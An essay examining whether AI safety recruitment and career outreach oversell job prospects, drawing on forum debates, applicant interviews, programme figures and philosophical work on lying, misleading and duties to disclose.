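# Honest messaging about job prospects in AI safety outreach and recruitment

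## How people are recruited into AI safety and what they risk

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, study how they work inside, and look for ways to keep them under human control. Policy staff draft rules and advise governments. Many others run organisations, award grants or explain the subject to the public. People in the field work at AI companies, charities, universities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

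AI safety is a young field, and people who want it to grow actively recruit for it. A field-builder is a person or organisation that recruits, trains, advises or places people in AI safety. Outreach is any message meant to interest people in the work, from an advertisement to a career guide. Much of it discusses job prospects, such as how badly the field needs people, how likely a newcomer is to find a paid job, and how long the search may take. Readers act on this information, some by spending a few evenings on a course and others by resigning from their jobs.

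### The size of the field

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, and estimates of their number are rough. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. By autumn 2026, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, was using a figure of a few thousand.

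The newest dated count, reported in March by Olson (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. After the companies declined to give her their own numbers, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff who do safety work. The firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai counted broadly and included fellows on temporary contracts. xAI did not respond, and the other three companies objected that the figure was too low but did not offer a better one. Anthropic added that safety work runs through all its key teams.

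Estimates of the field's size depend on what counts as AI safety work. An academic may study how language models fail full time and never call it AI safety. The totals are also hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now hold full-time AI safety roles. If the field has "over a thousand" people, that would make almost all of them graduates of one course provider. On the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course, BlueDot counts its alumni in the field only in the hundreds. Different definitions of a safety role probably explain part of the gap, and growth since 2025 may explain more. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of between one thousand and a few thousand people.

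### From a video to a job

A software engineer with a salaried job and no background in AI safety might first encounter it in a video, podcast or article. 80,000 Hours produces some of these, including a video series called AI in Context. If she were still a student, a university group might reach her first. Harvard has one, and an organisation called Kairos trains the students who run such groups.

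A newcomer who stays interested in AI safety takes a course. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and has since trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. Beginners can start with a free 90-minute lesson. The full courses are also free and take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Some graduates go on to a bootcamp, such as those ML4Good runs in Europe and elsewhere. In 2026, ML4Good looked for applicants who had already completed something like a BlueDot or university course and wanted to move towards a fellowship or a job.

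Around this point she may ask for advice. 80,000 Hours offers a free video call with an adviser, and applying takes about ten minutes. The charity cannot speak to everyone who applies, and an automated system now sorts applications first, according to its *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. Anyone can use 80,000 Hours' AI adviser without applying.

The next step is a fellowship, a selective and usually paid programme in which a newcomer works under a mentor for several weeks or months. MATS, one of the best known, ran its autumn 2026 fellowship for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. It paid fellows $5,000 a month, gave each a computing budget, and covered housing, meals and travel. Pivotal Research ran a nine-week programme in London early in 2026 with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, according to Harvard Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research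 Fellow Senior Research Fellow*. ERA runs a similar programme in Cambridge. Many fellowships accept people from outside universities and AI companies. Larkin (2026) collected funded programmes that do so in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, and found that most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning.

The acceptance rate of a programme or post is the share of applicants who receive an offer. Our engineer will face several rounds of selection, each with its own acceptance rate, because a place on a course does not guarantee a fellowship and a fellowship does not guarantee a job. Some fellows get more time before they have to look for a job. MATS reports that over 80% of its fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month.

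A placement rate is the share of a programme's participants who hold a defined kind of job at a defined time afterwards. MATS advertises that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. BlueDot's figure is 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months of a course. Readers cannot use these figures to rank the two programmes, because MATS is a selective fellowship, BlueDot's course is free, and the figures cover different jobs and periods.

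Real careers are less orderly than this. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer working on cloud automation at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers. A grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, let her leave Microsoft and helped pay for a master's degree. Some people skip the course because they already have a research record, and others do two fellowships before anyone hires them.

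### Who pays, and what the newcomer puts in

Donors pay for most of the path into AI safety. Coefficient Giving is the largest. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running table of funders, lists $400 million from it in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026, for all AI safety work and not only recruitment. BlueDot has raised $71 million since it began. The donors behind 80,000 Hours cover the cost of its calls because they expect many of the people it advises to do more good afterwards. Unusually for a training market, newcomers pay no fees and are not the customers. A donor can therefore be entirely satisfied with a programme that served the field well but left most of its applicants where they started.

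Her own contribution starts with unpaid time, both on courses and on applications. Each application form is short (MATS estimates one to two hours, BlueDot about 45 minutes for a career grant), but the hours add up for someone who applies to many programmes and then to many jobs. Interviews and work tests take more time.

Lost salary is the larger risk. Many employers will not hold a post open for ten weeks, so joining a full-time fellowship can mean resigning. The autumn MATS stipend is roughly $11,500 for the ten weeks, plus housing. That may be more than a recent graduate was earning, but it is a large pay cut for an experienced engineer with a mortgage. If she resigned to take part, she has neither the stipend nor her old job when the programme ends, unless she receives an extension or a job offer. Relocation adds to the difficulty, because a fellow housed in Berkeley may still have to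 pay rent at home and may leave behind a partner whose career is there.

Application timing can make quitting a job riskier. Larkin notes that programmes run on annual or semi-annual cycles with short application windows, and that many cohorts for the coming winter had closed by October 2026. MATS took applications for its autumn fellowship until 7 June, sixteen weeks before the start. Someone who resigns before checking the deadlines may live on savings for months before she can apply.

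BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* give $20,000 to $200,000 to people who work full time on moving into AI safety. BlueDot has awarded 84 of them, totaling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each on average. It has trained more than 10,000 people, so even if every grant went to a former student, under 1% of them received one. Most of the others never wanted to leave their jobs, but those who did had to find the money elsewhere.

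The risk of trying to enter AI safety also depends on how useful the experience is in other careers if the attempt fails. A year of machine learning research may impress an ordinary technology company. Other work in the field is less useful elsewhere, and 80,000 Hours warns that field-building jobs in particular offer relatively weak career capital, meaning skills and standing that help outside AI safety. The rewards of success can be considerable, though. In 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised a salary of £105,000 to £125,000 for an adviser in London (*Open position*), and many people would accept lower pay for work they think urgent.

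### Why the recruiter knows more

The engineer makes this decision once, perhaps twice, while an adviser at 80,000 Hours holds 10 to 12 career conversations a week, or around 500 a year. Before the charity automated part of its screening, its staff had reviewed over 20,000 applications by hand and held over 6,000 calls. A fellowship's staff know how many people applied last time, how many of them had backgrounds much like the engineer's, and how many got in. She knows these figures only if somebody publishes them or tells her.

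Most of what a newcomer can see comes from people who succeeded. Course providers and advisers display the names of the companies and institutes where their alumni work. The testimonials on the 80,000 Hours advising page come from people who work at organisations such as Anthropic and DeepMind, and Souly's story appears on a funder's list of past recipients. These accounts may be accurate, but a newcomer can't tell from them how many people made the same attempt and went back to their old work. On the same advising page, 80,000 Hours reports that 95% of the people it advised would recommend the service to a friend and that 76% changed their plans to something of higher impact. These figures measure satisfaction and intention, and a person can be counted in both without having found a job.

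Recruiters themselves have limited information about people who try to enter the field and don't stay, though. Coefficient Giving once surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% of them named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in their choice of path. This is decent evidence that recruitment influences people who end up in the field, but the survey could not capture those who tried and left, because they were not in the field to answer. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people who do not get involved are hard to survey. So a programme may know its exact acceptance rate but have only a vague idea of what happened to the applicants it rejected.

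A newcomer knows things that no recruiter can look up, such as how long her savings will last and how she takes rejection. To make a sensible decision, she also needs the recruiter's knowledge, which she gets only if the recruiter chooses to share it.

### What the messages look like

The call for the autumn 2026 MATS fellowship describes reducing AI risk as "one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained challenges". A field is talent-constrained when a lack of suitable people limits its progress more than a lack of money or ideas does. The call invites people from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience.

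BlueDot Impact's home page opens with "Only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well." Further down, it offers a fast route to a career in AI safety and, for people switching careers, money to fund the move. *The Bridge*, BlueDot's description of a grant programme still in development, makes a more demanding appeal. It says the field's biggest bottleneck is "getting the right people to go all-in" and addresses people with a strong track record who are ready to leave their current careers.

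Individuals write such appeals too. A former Google employee, now a community organiser in San Francisco, urged technology workers laid off by Meta to add AI safety to their job search. She told them that five to ten years in the industry had qualified them for much of what the field needs. She also advised them to keep up their ordinary applications and warned that the change would not be easy.

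Some people who responded to messages like these say that recruiters misled them, while many field-builders maintain that the shortage of suitable people is real. The first question is therefore whether outreach oversells the field. Recruiters who want to be candid then have to decide which figures on newcomers' prospects to publish, how to calculate them, and when to bring them up. An honest account of the odds may also turn away people the field needs.

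## The charge that outreach oversells the field, and the replies

By September 2024, Heramb Podar had made the charge in a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and much of the recruitment into AI safety grew out of it. Podar wrote that the movement does a "terrible job" of telling people how hard it can be to find work in AI safety. He argued that newcomers rely too heavily on its resources and come away with unrealistic expectations, which is unfair to them.

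When a reader asked what could be done, Podar made several suggestions. Advisers at 80,000 Hours could be more explicit in their calls about the odds and about how high funders set the bar. Fellowships and employers could include last year's numbers in their application forms; his example was "Only 10 out of 300 last year got selected". Local organisers could admit early on that they know little more than the people they are introducing to the subject. Podar also thought that newcomers overestimate how many openings there are because they receive so many links to organisations while hearing that the problem is neglected, meaning that few people work on it.

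Another reader agreed that hiring was hard but expected this to change fast, because spare funding and a supply of talented people would lead to many new organisations. The reader also thought that many people risked little by trying, since technical study for AI safety is useful elsewhere in the industry. The reader added that this applied less to people preparing for policy or field-building, and that people doing outreach should be slower to suggest the career to anyone who would face financial hardship if the attempt failed. A third participant doubted the forecast and predicted that organisations would find growth slow and painful, however much money they had.

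The doubter has so far been closer to the truth about hiring. The funding did arrive, but applicants still describe fierce competition. One programme, FIG, was fairly open to beginners in 2023 but now accepts fewer than 2% of applicants, according to someone familiar with it. The number of applicants seems to have grown faster than the number of places.

The claim that technical study is rarely wasted is harder to judge, because it assumes that an ordinary technology job will still be there if the attempt fails. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus described getting temporary work at an underfunded organisation and reaching final interviews at large AI companies, without knowing whether to persist. The writer had worked in software engineering and cybersecurity and feared that those jobs would not come back if AI kept improving. This is one anxious person's forecast, but anyone who takes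 the pace of AI seriously enough to change careers has some reason to share it.

### "We need more people"

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, published on 13 February 2026, Nick presented the charge as a puzzle about the labour market. Every new post on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. He argued that this does not look like a neglected problem at the level of jobs. Many of the organisations also had money, so he asked why they do not create more posts if the next five to ten years are as important as they say.

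He was uneasy about what the message implies for everyone outside the top few percent. Perhaps a few people are paid to do the work and the rest are supposed to volunteer, do research in their spare time, or earn to give (take a well-paid job in order to donate). That might be sensible, he wrote, but then recruiters should say so, because "we need more people" gives a very different impression from "a handful of elite roles exist".

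Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied within two hours. He said that applicants often have excellent credentials but still don't fit the post, because many posts require a particular skill and a good deal of background knowledge about AI safety or effective altruism. He also said that a problem can need more people while the organisations working on it lack the managers to take them on. He was describing a limit on absorption capacity, the number of new people that existing organisations can manage, mentor and pay. He added that competition is especially stiff at effective altruist organisations, and that there are many useful jobs elsewhere.

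Nick agreed that most of this was accurate but said it did not answer his criticism. He did not blame an employer with 300 good applicants for choosing the one who could start producing soonest with the least supervision. But applicants who hear "we need more people" then discover that the employer already has plenty of candidates and wants a very specific profile. By contrast, he said, when demand for technology companies jumped during the pandemic, they expanded quickly, hired people who were not quite ready, and trained them. He took this to be how employers behave when they are truly short of staff. He asked why, if management is what limits growth in AI safety, more of the money does not go into managers and training.

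The comparison with the pandemic is weaker support for his argument than he wanted. Large technology companies had revenue from customers, thousands of experienced managers, and room to absorb mistakes. A charity with twelve staff and two donors cannot hire the way they did. When somebody elsewhere in the thread cited Google's hiring habits in 2013, Ian Turner pointed out that Google then had nearly 50,000 employees and could take more risk on any one of them. Ula Zarosa, who has worked for charities in the movement, added that an organisation has to stay cost-effective and can't take people on just because they want jobs.

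His question about managers is harder to dismiss. If Barnes is right, a truthful appeal would be for people who can manage others or who already know the field well, not for "more people". Alex Parry, drawing on conversations with mid-career professionals, claimed that experienced managers in particular struggle to get in because employers value a couple of years inside the movement over a longer record of responsibility outside it. Other forum members downvoted his comment, and he said he was open to other explanations. But nobody in the exchange disputed that a strong candidate could hear the appeal, act on it and find no job.

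### The restaurant that runs out

In a comment on Nick's post, Ebenezer Dukakis illustrated the complaint with a story about a vegan restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city. Customers pour in at the weekend, and the jackfruit runs out after the first 50. People who drove across town go home annoyed, and they will be more annoyed if the owner tells them that the advertisement was accurate because the tacos really are delicious. Dukakis wanted the restaurant to keep advertising, but to say that there were tacos for the first 50 customers. He warned that an organisation that keeps disappointing people with technically correct statements damages its reputation and eventually runs out of people willing to come.

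One commenter, Larks, objected that restaurants don't work like this. Customers who miss out may decide that the dish must be wonderful and arrive earlier the next day, and a long queue is often seen as a sign of success. The same is probably true of some fellowships, whose low acceptance rates add to their prestige, but this is less comforting for someone who has spent months preparing. Anaeli V. amended the story to include this effort, so that customers must also explain why they like tacos, repeatedly and in slightly different words each time.

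The analogy has a weakness that none of them mentioned. Unlike a restaurant, which gains nothing from the customers it turns away, an employer gains from unsuccessful applicants, because a larger pool gives it a better chance of finding an exceptional person. Anaeli V. thought this gain was negligible. She argued, without offering measurements, that selection methods are too crude for an employer to notice much difference between the best person in a full pool and the best person in a tenth of it, so most of the applicants' time achieves almost nothing. If she is wrong, employers have a real reason to want many applicants, and the conflict between their interests and the applicants' is sharper than any between a restaurant and its customers.

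Selection also makes the honest advertisement harder to write. Anyone who reads "first 50 customers" knows to come early, but "ten out of 300" is an average, and a reader's own chance may be far above or below it. Some readers would still want the number. One commenter with small children, a demanding job and no degree from a top college wrote that if organisations could fill all their posts with recent elite graduates, there was no point in applying. The commenter added, "I'd like to know that, you know?", and resented only the uncertainty, not the possibility itself.

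### What applicants have put in

Most of these arguments rest on the impressions of people who chose to comment. A more systematic account came in 2026 from 25 interviews. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, and seven were with organisation leaders and people who work on hiring. The professionals had about 15 years of experience on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and health care. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

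At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. One had built tools for testing AI systems, unpaid, at night and on weekends. Another had gone through eight selection stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Seven said they could no longer justify putting in more, and five had started building their own projects instead. Three had obtained a transition grant or a paid fellowship.

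One employer received 670 applications for a single special projects post. If it made one hire, it accepted about 0.15% of applicants. That figure overstates the difficulty for a serious candidate, since recruiters also complained of applications written by AI and of people who, once on a call, could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. But if nine in ten applications were worthless, the remaining 67 applicants would still have had an average chance of only 1.5%. Another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready to advance immediately, so plausible candidates still outnumber jobs after the weak applications are removed.

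The interviews don't show how common these experiences are. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about problems in AI safety hiring, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer such an article than people who found work in a month. The interviewers also did not separate those who had succeeded from those still looking. The sample was 18 mid-career professionals, so it reveals little about students. The interviews do establish that some capable people believed the call for talent and made large sacrifices to answer it. The interviewers ended by asking whether the field should change its appeal if it would rather grow from within.

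In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes becoming alarmed in late 2025 by a video from AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours series. In this field, a "generalist" is usually a specialist in something other than research or policy, such as design, operations or communications. Marais booked calls with two other advice services, Probably Good and AI Safety Quest. Both told her that the field needed her skills and encouraged her to put volunteering first, but she seldom saw that need reflected on job boards.

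Marais followed their advice. She led the redesign of one organisation's events page and rebuilt another's whole website, and for six months she treated her paid work as the side project. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no contract. She does not accuse anybody of deceiving her and was hopeful about finding paid work. But she had heard "whispers of exploitation" from others, and she could see how exploitation might arise when worried people must work for free to get paid work and are expected to make sacrifices for the cause.

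Another job-seeker drew a blunter conclusion. This writer started a full-time search in March 2025, spent about seven months mainly on applications, and then published an essay telling people in the same position to stop applying and start doing useful work. The writer argued that entry-level posts had become practically impossible for entry-level people to get, and that anyone who expects powerful AI soon has no time for looking competent. The essay recommended finding a project that matters, noticing what it lacks, and offering to supply it.

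Many of the comments on the essay were about honesty. One described the usual sequence, in which a university group excites a student about AI safety, tells her that few people work on it and urges her to make it her career, and then her applications repeatedly fail. Another wanted fellowships to apologise in their announcements for how misleading their existence is, given how few people they can take. The essay's author asked employers to say how many people had applied before, what had decided the outcome, and whether they would seriously consider someone without the right visa or the listed experience. The author saw it as fake inclusivity to invite people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement when the real chance for such people is under 1%. One dissenter found applying useful because work tests had made them a better writer and a few organisations had sent helpful feedback.

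### Four complaints that people run together

People who say that outreach oversells the field may mean that a recruiter said something false, or something true but misleading. Others mean that nobody told them the odds, or that the advice they followed suits only people with savings. Recruiters would have to fix each of these problems differently, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

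There is little evidence of outright falsehood. None of the critics quotes a recruiter who promised a job or invented an acceptance rate. *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler*, an appeal to workers whom Meta had dismissed, did contain a factual error when it contrasted the sums going into AI with "a measly $50 million dollars". A commenter replied that the figure was out of date. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had granted $140 million in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had a founding budget of about $125 million, and the total from all sources might exceed $1 billion. The error made the field look both more neglected and poorer than it is, so it is unlikely to have raised anyone's hopes of a salary.

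The complaint that outreach misleads people with true statements has much better support. "We need more people" can be true of the problem whether or not there are vacancies, but the listener infers that if the field needs her, somebody will hire her, without any recruiter saying so. One reader of Marais made the same objection to the claim that AI safety is "bottlenecked on generalists". The reader argued that if demand were that strong, generalists would not have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and that recruiters should at least say the shortage is of highly skilled generalists. Cathy Bogaart, who has more than 20 years' experience in communications, had also heard that the field needed her skills but had not encountered the bottleneck people described. She suspected "a miscommunication about the need in the sector".

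These accounts show that the inference is easy to draw and that people act on it, but not how many readers draw it. A field-builder could find out cheaply by showing an advertisement to a hundred strangers and asking them to guess how many applicants get in.

The evidence that outreach is silent about the odds is mixed, because plenty of candid material exists. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns readers that there is no clear path to a job, that studying and searching will take about a year, and that they should make sure they can afford it. Marius Hobbhahn, writing as an employer in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* in November 2023, said that the supply of talent was high and that organisations could choose people able to contribute almost immediately. He advised candidates to apply widely because any single post might be hard to get.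 A career essay on the blog Cold Takes told readers not to rush into an AI job that suited them only moderately, and warned against a "time to be a hero" attitude.

The charge of silence is therefore wrong about the field as a whole, but it is more convincing against particular messages. Career guides reach people who are already looking for a job. Advertisements and videos reach people earlier, when they are deciding whether to care, and those people may take a course and rearrange their working lives before they read a guide. A warning that a post "might be hard to get" is also much less informative than Podar's figure of ten out of 300.

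On the charge that the advice suits only people with savings, there is good evidence that such people have an advantage. Karen Maria Alston, answering Marais, asked whether the present system selects people who can afford long uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. Marais replied that some of this selection might be appropriate where jobs depend on a small pool of donors, because the uncertainty continues after hiring. Three of the interviewed professionals said they could afford to try but knew others who could not.

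It is usually wrong to call this advice dishonest, though, because much of it states the condition under which it applies. The essay against applying was addressed to people with a financial safety net, and the guide for research engineers also mentions the cost. Pressuring people who don't meet the condition would be worse. One commenter on the essay reported seeing people pushed to leave jobs or degrees, and made to feel uncommitted if they hesitated, when quitting would have put their families in financial trouble. That is a single report without names or numbers, but it describes real harm, and field-builders would do well to ask former participants about such pressure.

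### What recruiters gain from large numbers

A course provider can count enrolments immediately, but finding out whether a graduate did useful work takes years, and finding out whether she would have done it anyway may be impossible. If donors judge the provider by enrolments, every extra sign-up counts as a success, even if the person has almost no prospect of a job. Her lost salary and wasted evenings don't appear in the provider's accounts. A provider that tries two advertisements and keeps the one that attracts more people will drift towards more hopeful wording, even if nobody there is cynical.

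Podar saw the same problem in how 80,000 Hours and local organisers measure their success. He wanted them to give more weight to a person who had completed an internship and published a paper, and less to one who had read a book and enjoyed a hackathon. He thought that rewarding books and hackathons encourages people to impress organisers with activity that leads nowhere.

There is also a reasonable argument for measuring outreach by the number of people it reaches. It was made in a discussion alongside *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* by someone choosing between a job in AI safety and one at 80,000 Hours. This person had heard about the AI safety job through 80,000 Hours, so they reasoned that joining the charity and causing even two more people to hear of such jobs might do more for AI safety than taking one. The reasoning works if those two people take jobs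 that would otherwise have gone unfilled or to someone worse. When hundreds already apply, two more people hearing of the vacancy may add nothing, but a recruiter who counts people reached will record the same success in either case.

Employers face a similar temptation because they decide how widely to advertise, but applicants do most of the work that follows. In the interview study, accounts of the time spent considering a candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. At those speeds, one person could get through 670 applications in about 6 to 56 hours. If each application took four hours to complete, the interviewers' illustrative figure, the 670 applicants would have spent 2,680 hours in total. Even if only a tenth of the applications took any real effort, the total would be 268 hours.

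Providers also have some incentive not to oversell. MATS and BlueDot both publish the share of their participants who later hold relevant jobs, and a provider that cares about that share has a reason not to enrol people who will lower it. Overselling could also damage a provider's reputation in a field of a few thousand people who read the same forums. The incentive to oversell is only grounds for suspicion, and none of the critics has produced a case of a recruiter choosing a misleading phrase to raise enrolment.

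### Admissions and attempts at better wording

In an earlier debate about jobs at effective altruist organisations in general, a contractor about to join 80,000 Hours wrote that its content might have inadvertently contributed to job-seekers' difficulty and frustration, but stressed that this was a personal opinion and not the charity's. Barnes conceded less in his reply to Nick. He explained why applicants and employers see the market so differently, but did not say that the message had been wrong. In another discussion he accepted that the movement might not be talent-constrained, but maintained that the problems it works on are. It would help newcomers to hear that distinction before they apply. The MATS call for autumn 2026, published after the February thread, still described the problem as talent-constrained without making the distinction.

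Defenders of the current wording point out that accurate wording is hard to find. Zarosa thought there were too few people with the right fit for the jobs on offer, but doubted that anyone could say so without deterring the people charities need.

Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, commented on Marais's post in response to the suggestion of advertising for "highly skilled" ones. He went through his options and found a drawback to each. A "senior" title signals years of experience and puts off talented young people. Inviting anyone who can do a certain task mostly tests applicants' self-confidence, as does the phrase "highly skilled generalist", which also sounds pretentious. Asking for people who have already done the task excludes those who could learn it quickly. Referrals from trusted colleagues avoid all these problems but only reach people within those colleagues' networks.

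Mark Aiken, who has worked in human resources, answered from the applicant's side. If an organisation advertises for an HR manager and mentions that it is recruiting fast, he might apply, because he has done that work. If it asks for a specialist who can also set salaries and handle employment law in several countries, he can see that he lacks some of the expertise and won't apply.

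## What recruiters owe the people they persuade

A recruiter who can't find perfect wording still has to decide what to say and what to add to it. Suppose he says "the field urgently needs more people", and a listener concludes that she will probably find work. Whether he has wronged her depends on what he believed and intended, and on what he knew but did not mention. Philosophers who write about deception distinguish these cases, and those who write about sales ask how much a person must volunteer when trying to persuade someone.

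### Lying, misleading and withholding

Under the traditional definition, a person lies when she tells somebody something she believes to be false and intends him to believe it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008). Philosophers dispute the details, but Thomas Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition requires the speaker to say something he believes to be false or does not believe to be true. A recruiter who sincerely thinks the field needs more people therefore does not lie when he says so, however his listener interprets it.

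He may still mislead her. Someone deliberately misleads a listener by saying something true in order to give them a false belief. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) gives the example of a speaker who wants to pass for an expert on statistics and truthfully mentions that she has appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel. Her listeners infer that she is an expert. Webber (2013) explains in *Liar!* that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them and telling them what is useful to know, so they take more from a remark than its literal content. Philosophers call this extra meaning conversational implicature.

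What a statement implies depends on its context. If a woman asks a career adviser about her prospects and he replies that the field urgently needs people, she will assume he has answered her question. The same words in a lecture on the dangers of AI imply much less about vacancies.

Withholding means staying silent about something the other person would want to know. Silence is not a lie on the traditional definition, but people can use it to deceive. Carson holds that withholding information amounts to deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption but doesn't mention it, so her client goes on believing he can't save any more tax. James Mahon, in a review of Carson's book *Lying and Deception*, doubts that the client's expectation proves the adviser intended to deceive him. Mahon seems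 right, but the client loses the same money either way, and an adviser can fail in a duty to inform without deceiving anybody. This matters in recruitment because outsiders can rarely establish what an adviser intended.

Recruiters who say "The field urgently needs more people" could commit several of these faults. A recruiter who thinks the field is full would be lying. One who believes the sentence, but hopes his listener will hear a job prospect in it, deliberately misleads her. Probably more often, the recruiter believes it and never considers how it sounds to someone looking for work, which Saul calls negligent misleading. In her example, a public health official knows that COVID-19 tests are scarce and truthfully announces that confirmed cases are falling, without considering how people who don't know about the shortage will interpret this. The recruiter is in much the same position,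 since he knows that paid posts are scarce and his listener may not.

Another recruiter might foresee the false inference, regret it, and say the sentence anyway. Many philosophers would not call this deception, because he does not intend to mislead her. But he is more to blame than the careless recruiter, since he saw the problem and could have prevented it by adding that there are far more applicants than jobs.

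Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone with a true statement is no better than lying, all else being equal. Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, thinks misleading is generally worse, because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means. Webber defends the ordinary view that lying is worse, arguing that a known liar loses all credibility, while people can still rely on what a known misleader states outright. He adds that not every lie is worse than every misleading statement. An engineer who resigns because of a false impression loses the same salary whether she was lied to or misled, so "technically true" is a poor defence on any of these views.

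Webber's argument has a practical use, though. Someone who suspects a misleading implication can ask a direct question, and the speaker must then tell the truth, lie or visibly dodge. His example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former British home secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times. In a career call, the engineer can ask, "Am I likely to find paid work?" Someone reading a poster has no one to ask, so whoever writes it should anticipate the question and include the answer.

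### When a recruiter must volunteer the odds

Nobody can tell everyone everything, so a useful rule has to require less. In *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales*, Carson (2001) proposes that salespeople should warn customers of potential hazards, refrain from lying and deception, answer questions about their products fully and honestly, and not steer customers towards purchases they have reason to think will harm them. Lee, in *Carson: Duties of Salespeople*, a summary for students, notes that the harm may be financial and that the last duty extends to purchases customers will regret. Carson calls these duties prima facie, meaning they hold unless something weightier overrides them.

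The duty to warn depends partly on what people already know. Carson thinks that a shopkeeper need not warn customers about tobacco, because almost everyone understands the risk. A car dealer who sells a car with anti-lock brakes must explain them, because a driver who pumps them in an emergency, as she would ordinary brakes, may cause an accident. The odds of finding work in AI safety need explaining for the same reason, because a newcomer who reasons as she would about an ordinary labour shortage will misjudge them.

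In *Alternative Approaches to Applied Ethics*, however, Holley (2002) replied to Carson's criticisms of Holley's work on sales. He objected to Carson's method of applying general rules and preferred to start from the context. The context makes the duty stronger in recruitment than in sales. A car buyer knows that the dealer wants to sell her a car. Someone who books a free call with a charity is closer to the tax adviser's client, because she has come for career advice and reasonably assumes that the adviser is on her side.

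According to Azmat (2025), in *Doing Things With Half-Truths*, the common law of contract and tort imposes no general duty to disclose, but people who share some information must add whatever is needed to stop it misleading. In a standard American illustration, a man selling land tells the buyer that two planned streets may take a small part of it, but doesn't mention a third that would do far more damage. He has committed fraud, although everything he said was true. *Lying and Omissions* (2018), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Lying*, likewise says that half-truths can be just as misleading and dangerous as lies. Whether or not the law covers recruitment pages, the same moral rule applies to them. A course provider that displays its most successful graduates is describing outcomes, so it should also say how typical they are.

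A recruiter's duty to explain job prospects grows with the gap between their knowledge and the listener's. They have less to explain if the listener could find the odds of getting a job in five minutes, but in AI safety the listener often can't.

Recruiters also owe more to people who rely more on their advice. Few of the strangers who see a poster will act on it, but an adviser who has read someone's CV and tells her to change careers expects her to take the advice seriously. The UNC School of Government's *Negligent Misrepresentation* (2020), a model instruction for North Carolina juries, similarly requires reasonable care from people who obtain or communicate information knowing or intending that others will rely on it.

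It also matters how much a person could lose and how easily they could undo the decision. Resigning from a job is harder to reverse than enrolling in a course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle that we must take due care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what we will do when we have good reason to believe they would suffer significant loss by relying on those expectations.

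Scanlon's principle covers only the speaker's own conduct. It applies directly to a fellowship that hints at a job afterwards, and less directly to an adviser who describes other organisations' hiring. The adviser can't control those organisations and may make a bad forecast in good faith. But if he is wrong, the listener suffers the same loss, and she relied on him because he seemed to know. We can reasonably expect him to take care with his forecasts, but not to always get them right.

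Taking care with candidates' expectations need not be burdensome. According to Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, Scanlon treats promises differently from other expectations. People must generally keep their promises, but if they have only created an expectation, they can instead warn the other person that it is mistaken. A recruiter who has never promised a job can therefore correct a candidate's mistaken expectation by warning her before she relies on it.

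Carson defends the duties he proposes with a version of the golden rule, which is a good test for a recruiter in doubt. Anyone who thinks it permissible to treat another person a certain way cannot consistently object when he, or someone he loves, is treated the same way in similar circumstances. Suppose a recruiter for another cause persuaded a field-builder's sister to quit her job without telling her that, as he knew, 49 out of 50 people like her never got a post. If the field-builder would be angry, he should not do the same to anyone else.

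### Several messengers, some of whom don't know

Newcomers rarely get all their information about AI safety careers from one person. A student group organizer, a course instructor and an adviser may each tell them something true and encouraging, and each may assume that one of the others has mentioned the odds of getting a job.

The student group, the adviser, and the fellowship or employer can't each give a candidate a third of the warning, because she needs all of it from somebody. Fellowships and employers should publish the figures, since often nobody else has them. The person who encourages an expensive step, usually the adviser, should check that she has seen them. The student group can pass them on but should not claim to know more than it does. She may then hear the same warning twice, but that takes only a minute.

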